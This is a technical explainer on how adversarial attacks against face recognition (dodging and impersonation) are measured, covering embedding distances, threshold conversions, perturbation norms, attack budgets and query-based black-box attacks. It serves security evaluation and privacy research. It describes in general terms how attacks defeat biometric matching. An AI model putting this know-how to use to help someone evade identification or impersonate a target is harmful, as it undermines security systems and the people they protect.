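# Measuring Adversarial Perturbations and Attack Success with Face Embedding Distances

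## How face recognition compares faces and what an attack tries to change

Face recognition automatically compares face images to check or establish who somebody is. People use it to unlock phones and pass through airports, and police use it to search for suspects among stored photographs. In modern systems, according to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a neural network extracts features from each image and the system then compares the features. These features are a list of numbers, which biometrics engineers call a template and machine-learning researchers call an embedding. The system treats two images as the same person if their embeddings are close together and as different people if they are far apart.

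An attacker can therefore try to fool such a system by changing the embedding. A pixel change that a person would hardly notice may move the embedding a long way. Researchers usually report the effect of such changes as distances between embeddings, since the system works with those distances. This is reasonable, but a distance alone does not establish a match, and many errors can arise in inferring one from the other.

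### From photograph to embedding

Before an image reaches the recognition network, a detector (commonly MTCNN or RetinaFace) locates the face and estimates the positions of five landmarks: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then rotates, scales and shifts the image so that the landmarks fall as close as possible to fixed positions in a standard template, and crops out a small square, often 112 by 112 pixels. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, describe this sequence as the normal one in deployed systems. Some systems also correct for pose or lighting, for instance by generating a frontal view of a turned head, as Kilany and Mahfouz (2025) explain in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*.

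These preparatory steps, called the front end, matter for measurement because any change to the original photograph has to pass through them, and the network receives only a resampled version. An attack can also succeed at this stage. If the detector finds no face, there is no embedding and no distance to report. Parlayıcı and colleagues count such a photograph as a success for the person hiding, because a system cannot match a face it cannot find.

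A deep convolutional network takes the cropped face and outputs the embedding, a vector that is then divided by its own length. Every embedding therefore has length 1 and lies on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, so embeddings differ only in direction. A system can compare two of them by the cosine of the angle between them (cosine similarity, where higher means more alike) or by the straight-line distance between them (where lower means more alike). For vectors of length 1, either figure converts exactly into the other. Recent systems mostly use the cosine, according to *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026).

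Why should the distance between two such points have anything to do with identity? Because the training procedure pushes the network to make it so. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, gave the idea its classic statement. Earlier deep networks for faces learned to sort photographs into a fixed set of known people, and engineers then borrowed one of the inner layers as a general description of a face, hoping that it would also work for strangers. The FaceNet team, at Google, trained the distance directly. Their training examples came in threes: an anchor photograph a, a second photograph p of the same person, and a photograph n of somebody else. Writing f for the network, they wanted every such triplet to satisfy

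||f(a) − f(p)||² + α < ||f(a) − f(n)||²

where α is a safety margin, which they set at 0.2. If the two photographs of one person lie at a squared distance of 0.5, then the stranger has to lie beyond 0.7. Whenever a triplet broke the condition, training adjusted the network to reduce the violation. The team used between 100 and 200 million face thumbnails of about 8 million people, and ended up with an embedding of 128 numbers per face.

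Squared distances between such embeddings range from 0, for identical embeddings, to 4, for opposite points on the sphere. To decide whether two photographs show the same person, a system compares their distance with a cutoff. To name an unknown face, it finds the labelled faces with the nearest embeddings. On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of test photographs, a cutoff of 1.242 classified 99.63% of the pairs correctly (98.87% without the extra alignment step).

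The network learns the link between distance and identity in training, so the link is only as reliable as training made it on faces like those in the training set. The FaceNet condition does not account for photographs that someone has altered on purpose. A distance also can't be interpreted without knowing which network produced it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a public benchmark of attacks on face recognition, computed the best cutoff on LFW for each of 15 recognition models and got values from 1.083 to 1.683. A pair of photographs at a squared distance of 1.4 would be classified as one person by their ArcFace model, whose cutoff was 1.432, but as two people by their FaceNet model, whose cutoff was 1.159.

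### Verification, identification and two kinds of error

Face recognition covers two tasks. In verification, or one-to-one comparison, the system checks whether two images show the same person, as when a phone compares the face in front of it with the one its owner enrolled. In identification, or one-to-many comparison, the system compares a new image, the probe, with a database of enrolled images, the gallery, to find out who the person is. Most research on attacks measures verification, partly because it has a standard test protocol. The National Academies point out that identification is harder in one respect, because a larger gallery is more likely to include a stranger who resembles the probe.

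To test verification one needs pairs of images whose true answer is known. A genuine pair shows one person twice, and an impostor pair shows two different people. The match threshold is the score at which the system starts to treat a pair as the same person. Two error rates follow from it:

- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs that the system wrongly accepts.
- The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine pairs that it wrongly rejects.

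Suppose a tester has 1,000 genuine pairs and 10,000 impostor pairs, and sets the threshold at a squared distance of 1.2. If 30 genuine pairs are further apart than that, the false non-match rate (FNMR) is 3%. If 10 impostor pairs are closer, the false match rate (FMR) is 0.1%. Lowering the threshold to 1.0 would reduce false matches but reject more genuine pairs, so the two rates need to be read together. How serious each error is depends on the use. In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave the example of a phone. Failing to recognise the owner is a nuisance because they have to try again, whereas a high FMR makes the phone insecure. Operators who worry about intruders therefore decide what FMR they can tolerate and set the threshold accordingly.

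Many papers write "false accept rate" (FAR) for the false match rate, and for a verification system the two are usually the same. They can differ when a false match causes a rejection. Biometric Update, a trade publication, gives the example of a person who truthfully says they have never registered in a database. If the system falsely matches them to an existing record, it wrongly rejects their registration.

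Commercial services add a complication. Amazon's Rekognition, for example, returns a confidence score between 0 and 100, but Amazon has not published the formula that turns an embedding comparison into that score.

### What the attacker changes, and to what end

An adversarial perturbation is a change made to an image to make a model give the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues define the attack as an optimisation problem with two distances, one between pixels and one between embeddings. The attacker starts with an image x and a reference image r, and may replace x with any image x′ whose pixels stay within a fixed budget ε of the original, for example with no pixel value changed by more than 16 steps on the usual 255-step scale. Within that limit, the attacker looks for the x′ whose embedding has the most useful distance from the embedding of r.

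In dodging, r shows the same person as x, and the attacker wants the distance to be as large as possible so that the two images stop matching. In impersonation, r shows someone else the attacker has chosen, called the target person, and the attacker wants the distance to be as small as possible so that the images match. Kilany and Mahfouz call dodging "obfuscation", and makers of privacy tools call it "protection".

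Yang and colleagues consider impersonation generally harder than dodging. A likely reason is that, under a strict threshold, only a small cap of the sphere around the target person's embedding counts as a match. An impersonator's embedding has to fall inside that cap, while a dodger's can fall anywhere outside the cap around their own reference embedding. An attack can also mix the two goals. *Machine Pareidolia* (2026) presents a privacy tool that protects a photograph by making it match a chosen other face. Whether the photograph still matches its owner has to be checked separately, against a different reference image.

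Results also depend heavily on what the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate how each pixel affects the embedding. In a black-box test, the attacker has neither, but may be able to send images to the system and read the scores it returns. Kim and colleagues study attackers who get only a few dozen to a few hundred such queries. An attacker who gets no feedback usually computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, one they do have, and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the evaluated model.

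Papers on privacy tools commonly test transfer with four recognition networks, computing the perturbation on three and scoring it on the fourth, then rotating until each network has been evaluated. The choice of network can change the result a great deal. In a comparison in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026), one version of a tool called OPOM, with ArcFace as the surrogate, had a protection rate of 68.5% against ArcFace and 43.3% against another network, IR50. The protection rate here is the share of searches in which the right person was not the top match. A reported success rate is incomplete unless it names both the surrogate and evaluated models.

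### Who measures attacks

Security testers want to know how easily an outsider could get past a recognition system before a bank or a border agency relies on it, so for them a high attack success rate is a bad result. Yang and colleagues built their benchmark for this purpose and ran attacks against the 15 models already mentioned, nine models with defences, and two commercial services.

Makers of privacy tools want face recognition to fail. Companies index faces from photographs people post online without asking them, and altering a photograph before posting it might prevent a match. Parlayıcı and colleagues trace this line of work to two tools, Fawkes and LowKey. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) divides the methods into faint noise across the pixels, visible but natural-looking changes to a person's appearance, and alterations confined to part of the face or to something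 the person wears. These tools are promoted for their high success rates, with published figures above 90% against black-box models.

The two groups make much the same calculations, but neither has official evaluations and standards like those for ordinary accuracy testing. NIST runs independent evaluations of recognition algorithms on large photograph collections. ISO/IEC 19795-1, the international standard for testing biometric accuracy, defines the error rates above but does not cover deliberate attacks, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for it, *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting*. Researchers have mostly made up their own procedures, and Parlayıcı and colleagues found inconsistencies in how thirteen privacy methods prepare images for testing.

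### Pixels, embeddings and decisions

An evaluator with a perturbed photograph and a recognition model can measure how much the pixels changed and how far the embedding moved. What can the evaluator conclude from those two measurements about whether the attack worked?

The pixel size of a perturbation and the size of the embedding shift it causes do not by themselves determine whether an attack succeeds. The result also depends on how close the photograph's distance already is to the threshold and on the direction of the shift. Suppose Anna and Ben each want to avoid being recognised by a system that uses FaceNet's LFW threshold of 1.242. Anna's photograph is at a squared distance of 0.40 from the one the system has on file for her, and Ben's is at 1.10 from his, so both match. Each photograph then receives a perturbation of the same pixel size, which turns its embedding 20 degrees directly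 away from the one on file. Anna's distance rises to about 0.91, and the system still recognises her. Ben's rises to about 1.77, and the system no longer recognises him. If Ben's embedding had instead turned 20 degrees towards the one on file, his distance would have fallen to about 0.54, making him easier to recognise.

The embedding shift compares an image with its own unperturbed version, while the match decision normally compares it with a different photograph. Many privacy papers use the unperturbed version as the reference for both, so the shift and the score are the same number. Every person trying to avoid a match then starts at a distance of zero from the reference, which wasn't true of Anna or Ben.

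The same reasoning applies to averages over thousands of images. Parlayıcı and colleagues, who favour a measure based on cosine similarity for some purposes, warn that a shift of a given size cannot be converted into an error rate without a threshold and a population. The threshold sets the cutoff for a match, and the population determines how many pairs are close enough to that cutoff for the shift to move them across it. A perturbation that would defeat a system whose genuine pairs mostly resemble Ben's will have little effect on one whose genuine pairs mostly resemble Anna's.

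## Computing cosine similarity and Euclidean distance

The example of Anna and Ben left out the conversion between degrees and squared distances. Anna's squared distance of 0.40 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.80, or an angle of about 37 degrees. Turning her embedding 20 degrees further away makes the angle 57 degrees, the cosine 0.55 and the squared distance 0.91. Each of these figures can be calculated from any other with simple geometry. Published attack results often need this conversion before they can be compared, because papers report different figures and sometimes use different names for the same one.

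### The formulas

Let u and v be two embeddings, each a list of n numbers. The dot product u · v is the sum u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ, and the length ||u|| is the square root of u · u. Then:

- Cosine similarity: cos θ = (u · v) / (||u|| ||v||)
- Angle: θ = arccos(cos θ)
- Euclidean distance: d = ||u − v|| = √((u₁ − v₁)² + … + (uₙ − vₙ)²)
- Squared Euclidean distance: d² = ||u − v||²

Multiplying out the squared distance gives

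||u − v||² = ||u||² + ||v||² − 2(u · v)

If both embeddings have length 1, the first two terms add up to 2 and the dot product is the cosine itself, so

d² = 2 − 2 cos θ, or equally cos θ = 1 − d²/2

For unit-length embeddings, Euclidean distance decreases as cosine similarity increases. A cutoff on one measure therefore gives exactly the same decisions as the equivalent cutoff on the other.

Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance rank individual pairs of unit-length embeddings the same way, but their averages can rank attacks differently. Suppose impersonation attack A brings two images to cosines of 0.90 and −0.10 with the target person, while attack B brings both to 0.42. B looks better by average cosine (0.42 versus 0.40), but A looks better by average unsquared distance (0.97 versus 1.08). Average squared distance always ranks attacks the same way as average cosine because squared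 distance is a linear function of cosine, but average unsquared distance and average angle may not.

The cosine also changes unevenly with rotation. Increasing the angle between an embedding and a reference from 0 to 10 degrees lowers the cosine by 0.015, while increasing it from 70 to 80 degrees lowers it by 0.168. When a perturbed embedding is compared with the same image's clean embedding, the angle starts at zero, so a small drop in cosine can correspond to a sizeable rotation.

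### Converting published thresholds

Many privacy papers use a cosine similarity of 0.241 as the match threshold for the IRSE50 network. This is equivalent to a squared Euclidean distance of 2 − 2 × 0.241 = 1.518, a Euclidean distance of √1.518 ≈ 1.232, and an angle of about 76 degrees.

Yang and colleagues published the RobFR benchmark's thresholds as squared distances, so the cosine threshold is 1 minus half the printed value. Their FaceNet threshold of 1.159 becomes 0.42, and their ArcFace threshold of 1.432 becomes 0.284. The table lists the converted thresholds for all 15 models, in order of cosine.

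| Model | Accuracy on LFW (%) | Squared distance | Distance | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-IR | 99.2 | 1.083 | 1.041 | 0.46 | 62.7° |
| FaceNet | 99.2 | 1.159 | 1.077 | 0.42 | 65.1° |
| SphereFace-IR | 99.6 | 1.277 | 1.130 | 0.36 | 68.8° |
| SphereFace | 98.2 | 1.301 | 1.141 | 0.35 | 69.5° |
| Softmax-IR | 99.6 | 1.315 | 1.147 | 0.34 | 70.0° |
| ArcFace | 99.5 | 1.432 | 1.197 | 0.28 | 73.5° |
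| ArcFace-IR | 99.7 | 1.445 | 1.202 | 0.28 | 73.9° |
| CosFace | 98.7 | 1.507 | 1.228 | 0.25 | 75.7° |
| MobileNetV2 | 99.3 | 1.547 | 1.244 | 0.23 | 76.9° |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 99.2 | 1.552 | 1.246 | 0.22 | 77.1° |
| CosFace-IR | 99.7 | 1.552 | 1.246 | 0.22 | 77.1° |
| MobileFace | 99.5 | 1.578 | 1.256 | 0.21 | 77.8° |
| ResNet50 | 99.7 | 1.618 | 1.272 | 0.19 | 79.0° |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 99.5 | 1.619 | 1.272 | 0.19 | 79.0° |
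| MobileNet | 99.4 | 1.683 | 1.297 | 0.16 | 80.9° |

Each network has its own similarity scale, so a higher cosine threshold doesn't mean a better or stricter model. AM-IR and ShuffleNetV2 are equally accurate on LFW, though their thresholds are 0.46 and 0.22. The five models whose names end in "IR" share one architecture and differ in the training loss (the quantity that training minimizes), yet their thresholds range from 0.22 to 0.46.

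Cosine thresholds can differ even between models with the same name. The privacy papers that use 0.241 for IRSE50 use 0.409 for FaceNet and 0.302 for MobileFace. The FaceNet threshold is close to RobFR's 0.42, but the MobileFace threshold is well above RobFR's 0.21. Research groups can train different networks under the same name and choose thresholds by different rules.

### Where conversions go wrong

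The most common mistake is confusing squared and unsquared Euclidean distance. In *FaceNet*, Schroff and colleagues report that a threshold of 1.1 would correctly classify every pair in their example photographs, and they give 4.0 as the distance between opposite points. Opposite points on a unit sphere are only 2 apart in a straight line, so the 1.1 must be a squared distance, equivalent to a cosine similarity of 1 − 1.1/2 = 0.45. Anyone who reads it as unsquared gets 1 − 1.1²/2 = 0.395 and accepts pairs that the intended threshold rejects. The error grows as the threshold rises above 1. The same paper's LFW threshold of 1.242 is equivalent to a cosine of 0.379 as a squared distance but only 0.229 as an unsquared one.

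Papers call both the squared and the unsquared distance "Euclidean", so the name doesn't identify which one was used. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (Khedr, Xiong and He, 2023) converts a "Euclidean threshold" T to a cosine by 1 − T/2, which is correct only if T is a squared distance. A range of 0 to 4 is the surest sign of a squared distance.

"Cosine distance" normally means 1 − cos θ, so lower values mean more alike. Song, Wu and Yang (2018), in *Attacks on State-of-the-Art Face Recognition using Attentional Adversarial Attack Generative Network*, count an impersonation as successful when the "cosine distance" to the target person is more than 0.45. Under the normal definition, an image would then succeed by looking unlike the target. They clearly mean cosine similarity, because they also use the term for their similarity score, and their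 training loss contains the usual cosine distance under the name "cosine loss".

Some papers mix distance metrics within one table. *HYDRO* (2026), which is about removing identity from face images, lists limits of 0.76 for ArcFace and 0.93 for FaceNet at a false match rate of one in a thousand. The ArcFace limit is a cosine distance, equivalent to a similarity of 0.24. The FaceNet limit is a Euclidean distance, equivalent to a similarity of 0.57 if unsquared or 0.54 if squared. Either way, FaceNet has the higher similarity threshold, even though its distance limit is the larger number.

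Some papers also rescale cosine scores to run from 0 to 1, usually as (1 + cos θ)/2. *SIG* (2024), which presents synthetic faces for testing recognition systems, reports scores on such a scale, where 0.5 means that two embeddings are at right angles. A reader could easily mistake 0.5 for a borderline match, but it is an ordinary score for two different people. This scale turns the threshold of 0.241 into 0.62 and halves every difference, so a drop of 0.40 in cosine becomes a drop of 0.20.

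Rescaling also makes sign errors harder to spot. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity-based Gray-box Adversarial Attack Against Deep Face Recognition*, define a dissimilarity between 0 and 1, where lower means more alike, but print its formula as 0.5 × cos + 0.5, which increases as faces become more alike. The plus sign should almost certainly be a minus. Their successful impersonations of people enrolled with FaceNet have an average dissimilarity of 0.0032 to the target image, which is a cosine of 0.994 with a minus sign, a nearly perfect match, but −0.994 with the printed plus sign, meaning the embeddings point in nearly opposite directions. Under the corrected formula, their thresholds of 0.2967 for FaceNet and 0.4146 for InsightFace correspond to cosines of 0.41 and 0.17.

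Khedr and his co-authors also write that cosine similarity ranges from 0 to 1. This is true of vectors with no negative entries, such as word counts, but face embeddings have negative entries, so their cosine similarity can be negative. Clipping negative scores to zero would remove part of a dodging attack's effect on the average score.

### Embeddings that do not have length 1

All these conversions assume that both vectors have length 1. If an evaluator doesn't divide each vector by its length, the face that is closer by cosine similarity can be farther by Euclidean distance.

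Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can rank embeddings differently when the embeddings have different lengths. For a reference embedding r = (1, 0), candidate a = (3, 0) has a cosine similarity of 1 because it points in the same direction, but it lies 2 units away. Candidate b = (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine similarity of 0.6 and lies only 0.89 units away, so it is the closer match by Euclidean distance but not by cosine similarity. Scaling a to length 1 turns it into (1, 0), which reduces its distance to r to 0, and both measures then rank a first.

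In attack research, this mistake can make a perturbation appear to affect matching when it does not. If a perturbation doubles the length of an embedding from 20 to 40 without changing its direction, the unnormalised distance between the two versions is 20, far beyond any threshold in the table. Yet a system that scales its embeddings to unit length gets exactly the same match scores as before. The mistake is easy to catch by printing the embedding lengths or by looking for squared distances above 4, which unit-length embeddings cannot produce.

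Dividing an embedding by its length discards information that several training methods use. *MagFace* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) introduces a training loss and proves that, under it, an embedding gets longer as its face becomes easier to recognise. The length therefore also serves as a quality score. A later method, AdaFace, relies on the finding that length correlates with visual quality as measured by BRISQUE, an automatic score that needs no undistorted reference image. It uses the length to set a different margin in the loss for each training photograph.

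More recent work has found that embedding length is an imperfect guide to image quality. *FunFace* (Babnik, Boutros et al., 2026) compared the lengths of AdaFace embeddings with three estimates of how useful an image is for recognition. Usefulness rose with length among the less useful images but fell with length among the more useful ones. The paper also tested whether visual quality is the right thing to measure by discarding the worst images and recomputing the FNMR. Discarding by a score designed for recognition gradually reduced the FNMR, but discarding by BRISQUE, which measures visual quality, increased it. *Learning to Attract and Repel* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that motion blur, obstructions and lighting can make an embedding much longer, so that an unidentifiable face gets a high quality score.

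The embedding's length is still worth recording in an attack study before the software discards it. Some systems reject images of low estimated quality, and if a system estimates quality from the length, a perturbation could cause a rejection that cosine similarity does not reveal. However, a change in length is only weak evidence that quality has changed, and no evidence that the match score has.

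### What counts as a high or low cosine

Although the cosine ranges from −1 to 1, in a space of 512 dimensions, a common size for face embeddings, a value of 0 does not mean halfway similar and 0.241 does not mean a weak resemblance.

If two directions are chosen independently and uniformly at random, the space can be rotated so that the first lies along the first axis. Their cosine is then the first coordinate of the second unit vector. The squares of that vector's 512 coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/512. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the average cosine is zero and the standard deviation is √(1/512), or about 0.044. Nearly all random pairs have a cosine between −0.13 and 0.13, so the angle between them is within about 8 degrees of a right angle.

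This explains why impersonation can be hard even though the threshold angle looks large. On a sphere in three dimensions, the points within 76 degrees of a given point cover 38% of the surface. In 512 dimensions, only about one random direction in 60 million falls within 76 degrees of a given direction.

Cosine similarities between different people's face embeddings (impostor cosines) spread more widely around zero than those between random directions. Parlayıcı and colleagues compared all 124,750 pairs among 500 portrait photographs on seven recognition networks, and the standard deviation of the impostor cosines ranged from 0.059 to 0.161, with FaceNet the highest. Random directions would have a standard deviation of 0.161 in a space of only about 39 dimensions (1/0.161²), and 0.059 in one of about 290. For IRSE50, impostor cosines on aligned faces have an average of 0.022 and a standard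 deviation of 0.095, so a cosine of 0.241 is only 2.3 standard deviations above the average, compared with 5.5 for random directions.

One cause is that embeddings do not use all their dimensions equally. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (2018) distinguishes the number of coordinates from the number of ways the embeddings actually vary, and compares faces in a 10-dimensional space as well as the original 512-dimensional one. *Do Not Return Similarity* (2019) found that 128-dimensional FaceNet embeddings were only about 1% more accurate than 64-dimensional ones, and that 256 or 512 dimensions gave worse accuracy. The unevenness also differs between networks. Kim and colleagues measured how close embeddings of LFW photographs lay to a subspace containing their main directions of variation, and found that some networks' embeddings lay much closer to it than others.

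The choice of people and photographs also matters. Strangers may resemble each other, and the similarity scores in *SIG* varied with the racial group and the recognition network. The highest-scoring tail came from ArcFace on synthetic faces of the Indian group, and may reflect bias in the recognition network, the image generator, or both. Backgrounds and framing can also raise the similarity scores of strangers. When Parlayıcı and colleagues fed MobileFace whole photographs instead of aligned faces, the average impostor cosine rose from 0.018 to 0.090.

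The standard deviation describes typical pairs of strangers but gives little information about the rare, very similar pairs, which matter most in a strict system. If an operator tolerates one false match per million comparisons, the most confusable impostor pairs alone determine the threshold, as *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) points out. Calculating that threshold from the mean and standard deviation by assuming a normal distribution is therefore unreliable.

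The effect of a dodging perturbation should therefore be measured against the cosine normally found between strangers, which is near 0, rather than against −1. A photograph that no longer resembles its owner should score about the same, with a squared distance near 2. Suppose a perturbation lowers the cosine between a person's new photograph and their enrolled one from 0.70 to 0.05. The cosine has fallen only 38% of the way to −1 but about 93% of the way to 0, and the two images now score like photographs of two unrelated people.

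## Measuring how large a perturbation is

Noise too faint to see and a black rectangle across the eyes can both lower a photograph's similarity score against the same person's enrolled picture from 0.70 to 0.05. Because the score is the same in both cases, evaluators report the size of the change to the image alongside the embedding shift.

### The change in the image

Write x for the clean image, x′ for the altered one, and δ for the difference x′ − x. An aligned colour face of 112 by 112 pixels consists of n = 37,632 numbers, three per pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. The simplest measures use nothing but δ:

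- L∞ norm: the largest change to any single number
- L2 norm: √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²)
- Normalised L2 norm: the L2 norm divided by √n, which gives a typical change per number
- Mean squared error (MSE): (δ₁² + … + δₙ²)/n, the square of the normalised L2 norm

Yang and colleagues report the normalised L2 norm because their 15 models take images of different sizes and the plain L2 norm grows with the number of pixels. The values also depend on the pixel scale. Many papers rescale pixels from the usual 0 to 255 range to run from 0 to 1, which divides the norms by 255 and the MSE by 65,025. An L∞ limit of 8/255 on the 0 to 1 scale is the same as a limit of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

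L∞ and L2 can rank two changes differently. Turning one black pixel white gives an L∞ norm of 255 but a normalised L2 norm of 2.3, while changing every channel value by 8 gives 8 on both measures.

None of these measures depends on how the changes are arranged. Suppose one copy of a photograph is brighter by 8 steps everywhere, and in another copy each pixel value goes up or down by 8 at random. The L∞ norm, normalised L2 norm and MSE are identical for the two copies (8, 8 and 64), but the first looks like the same photograph in slightly brighter light, while the second looks grainy.

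The structural similarity index (SSIM) tries to capture this difference. It compares the two images, here called a and b, in small windows:

SSIM = [(2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐ_b + c₂)] / [(μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂)]

Here μ is a window's average brightness, σ² is its variance, σₐ_b is the covariance between the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. The overall score is the average over all windows, and 1 means identical images. On a smooth patch of cheek with an average brightness of 120 and a variance of 16, the brightened copy scores about 0.998 and the grainy copy about 0.59. Some papers instead report a distance called DSSIM, usually defined as (1 − SSIM)/2.

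SSIM also has flaws. Many implementations convert the images to greyscale first, so a change of hue that keeps the grey value the same does not lower the score. Averaging over windows reduces the effect of a strong change confined to a small area. Shifting the whole picture by a pixel lowers the score, although nobody would notice the shift. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) addresses the problem of shifts by aligning the two images before computing SSIM, and calls the result the perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS).

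LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) uses a neural network instead of a formula. It passes both images through a network trained on general photographs and measures how far apart the network's internal features are, so lower values mean the images are more alike. Attackers can fool this network too, and *LipSim* (Ghazanfari et al., 2024) demonstrates such attacks on leading learned similarity measures. A milder version of the problem arises when an attack minimises LPIPS while computing the perturbation. The final value is then low partly because the attack optimised for it, so an independent measure would be better evidence that the change is hard to see.

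All of these measures assume that x′ is an edited copy of x. They are of little use for a second photograph of the same person, because turning the head changes almost every pixel. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) therefore limits each kind of change in its own units, for example up to 45 degrees of pose or glasses that cover up to 7% of the image. Of the nine systems tested, one of the most robust to changes of pose was among the least robust to adversarial glasses, so resistance to one kind of change is a poor guide to resistance to another.

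### Fixing the budget or fixing the outcome

Evaluators can either fix an image-space perturbation budget and count how many attacks succeed within it, or require every attack to succeed and report how small the perturbation could be.

The fixed budget is more common. Yang and colleagues allow an L∞ change of 8 steps, or a normalised L2 change of 4, in their black-box tests. *A Multi-task Adversarial Attack Against Face Authentication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also uses 8 steps, and criticises a competing method for needing 16. A single budget is easy to reproduce but can hide differences between attacks. If every attack succeeds at 8 steps, they all score 100%, even though one may have needed 1 step and another 7.

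In the other design, Yang and colleagues search for the smallest budget at which an attack changes the model's decision on a pair. They increase the budget until the attack works, then narrow it down with ten rounds of binary search, and report the median over all pairs. Against their ArcFace model, the median normalised L2 change for dodging was 0.79, which is less than one step on the 0–255 scale per pixel value.

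The figure of 0.79 is the smallest change that a particular attack found, so the true minimum may be lower. Against the benchmark's ResNet50 model, the one-step FGSM attack needed a median change of 1.53 to dodge recognition, while the slower Carlini and Wagner attack needed 0.79. A weak attack can also make a defence look better than it is. Compressing images as JPEGs before recognition raised the FGSM figure to 2.46, well above that of any undefended model, but the Carlini and Wagner figure was 0.75, in the middle of the range for undefended models (0.54 to 0.85).

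The measured benefit of a defence also depends on the norm. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, raised the median dodging budget for one iterative attack to 10.34 in L∞, nearly six times that of the best undefended model, but the improvement in normalised L2 was only about two and a half times. The training had used L∞ perturbations, and the protection carried over only partly to L2. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on unattacked LFW images to 91.3%.

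Requiring the attack to succeed suits attackers who can only send images to a system and see whether it reports a match. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, start every attack from an image that already succeeds. This is random noise for dodging, since it does not match anyone, and the target person's own photograph for impersonation. The attack then moves the image step by step towards the attacker's photograph, keeping only changes that preserve the success. Because the success rate is 100% from the first query, the paper instead compares methods by the error that remains between the image and the attacker's photograph after a given number of queries.

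The table below converts the paper's average MSE for dodging ArcFace into steps out of 255 by taking the square root and multiplying by 255. Each figure is based on 500 pairs of LFW photographs.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES-LO | 95 | 50 | 39 | 31 |
| Boundary | 40 | 32 | 9.9 | 1.2 |
| Optimization | 31 | 19 | 13 | 2.5 |
| Evolutionary (Dong and colleagues) | 13 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

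The ranking of attacks by perturbation size depends on the number of queries, so a comparison is incomplete without a query count. The optimization attack does better than the boundary attack at 5,000 queries but worse at 10,000. The evolutionary attack is ten times better than the boundary attack at 5,000 queries but only slightly better at 100,000.

A few pairs that need large changes can dominate the average MSE, though not the median, because MSE squares the changes. Attacks that never succeed have no minimum perturbation to report. When Dong and colleagues tested a commercial service, they left NES-LO out of the comparison because it produced no successful image within 10,000 queries. If an evaluator drops only the failed pairs and averages the rest, an attack that works on a few easy faces can appear to need smaller perturbations than one that works on all of them.

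A curve of success rate against budget combines the two designs. For each budget ε, it shows the share of pairs whose minimum perturbation is at most ε. Suppose five pairs have minimum perturbations of 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 2 and 6 steps. The curve reaches 20% at 0.5, 60% at 1.1, 80% at 2 and 100% at 6. It crosses 50% at the median, 1.1. After finding each pair's minimum once, an evaluator can read off the success rate for any budget.

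If the curves of two models cross, which model is more robust depends on the budget. If a curve starts above zero, the model was already wrong about some pairs before any attack, and the evaluator has counted them as successes. A white-box curve that levels off below 100% at very large budgets usually indicates a fault in the attack, because an attacker who can change every pixel freely could submit another person's photograph.

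### How far the embedding must move

Evaluators can also describe the same attacks by their embedding shift. As the example of Anna and Ben showed, shifts of the same size can break a match, leave it intact or strengthen it. Geometry sets exact limits on how much a shift of a given size can affect a match.

Let u be the embedding of the clean image, u′ that of the altered image and r that of the reference, all of length 1. Let θ be the angle between u and r, and φ the angle between u and u′, which is the shift. Both r and u′ can be split into a part along u and a part at right angles to it:

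r = cos θ · u + sin θ · v

u′ = cos φ · u + sin φ · w

where v and w are unit vectors perpendicular to u. Multiplying the two together gives the new match score:

u′ · r = cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ (v · w)

The last factor, v · w, is the cosine between two directions, so it lies between −1 and 1, and the score lies between cos(θ + φ) and cos(θ − φ) as long as θ + φ is at most 180 degrees. A shift of φ can therefore change the angle to the reference by at most φ. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (Schubert, 2021) derives the same limits for database search and shows that no tighter ones are possible from the two angles alone.

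If a genuine pair has a cosine similarity of 0.6 and the system's match threshold is 0.3, the angle between the two embeddings is 53.1 degrees and the threshold angle is 72.5 degrees. An attack that shifts an embedding by less than 19.4 degrees therefore cannot break the match, whatever the direction of the shift.

If the perturbation shifts the embedding by 60 degrees, the altered image has a cosine of 0.5 with its original. Its angle to the reference can then be anything from 6.9 to 113.1 degrees, and the score anything from 0.99 to −0.39. A large shift is therefore necessary to break the match but does not guarantee it, since at 6.9 degrees the altered photograph matches the reference far better than the clean one did.

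The formula also gives the score for a shift in a random direction. In 512 dimensions, v · w is then close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.044, so the score is roughly cos θ × cos φ. For the 60-degree shift this is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, give or take 0.03, almost exactly at the threshold. An attacker therefore needs to rotate the embedding about 60 degrees in a random direction to break this match, compared with 19.4 degrees directly away from the reference. Real embeddings vary in fewer than 512 dimensions, as the spread of impostor scores showed, so the uncertainty around 0.30 would be larger for them.

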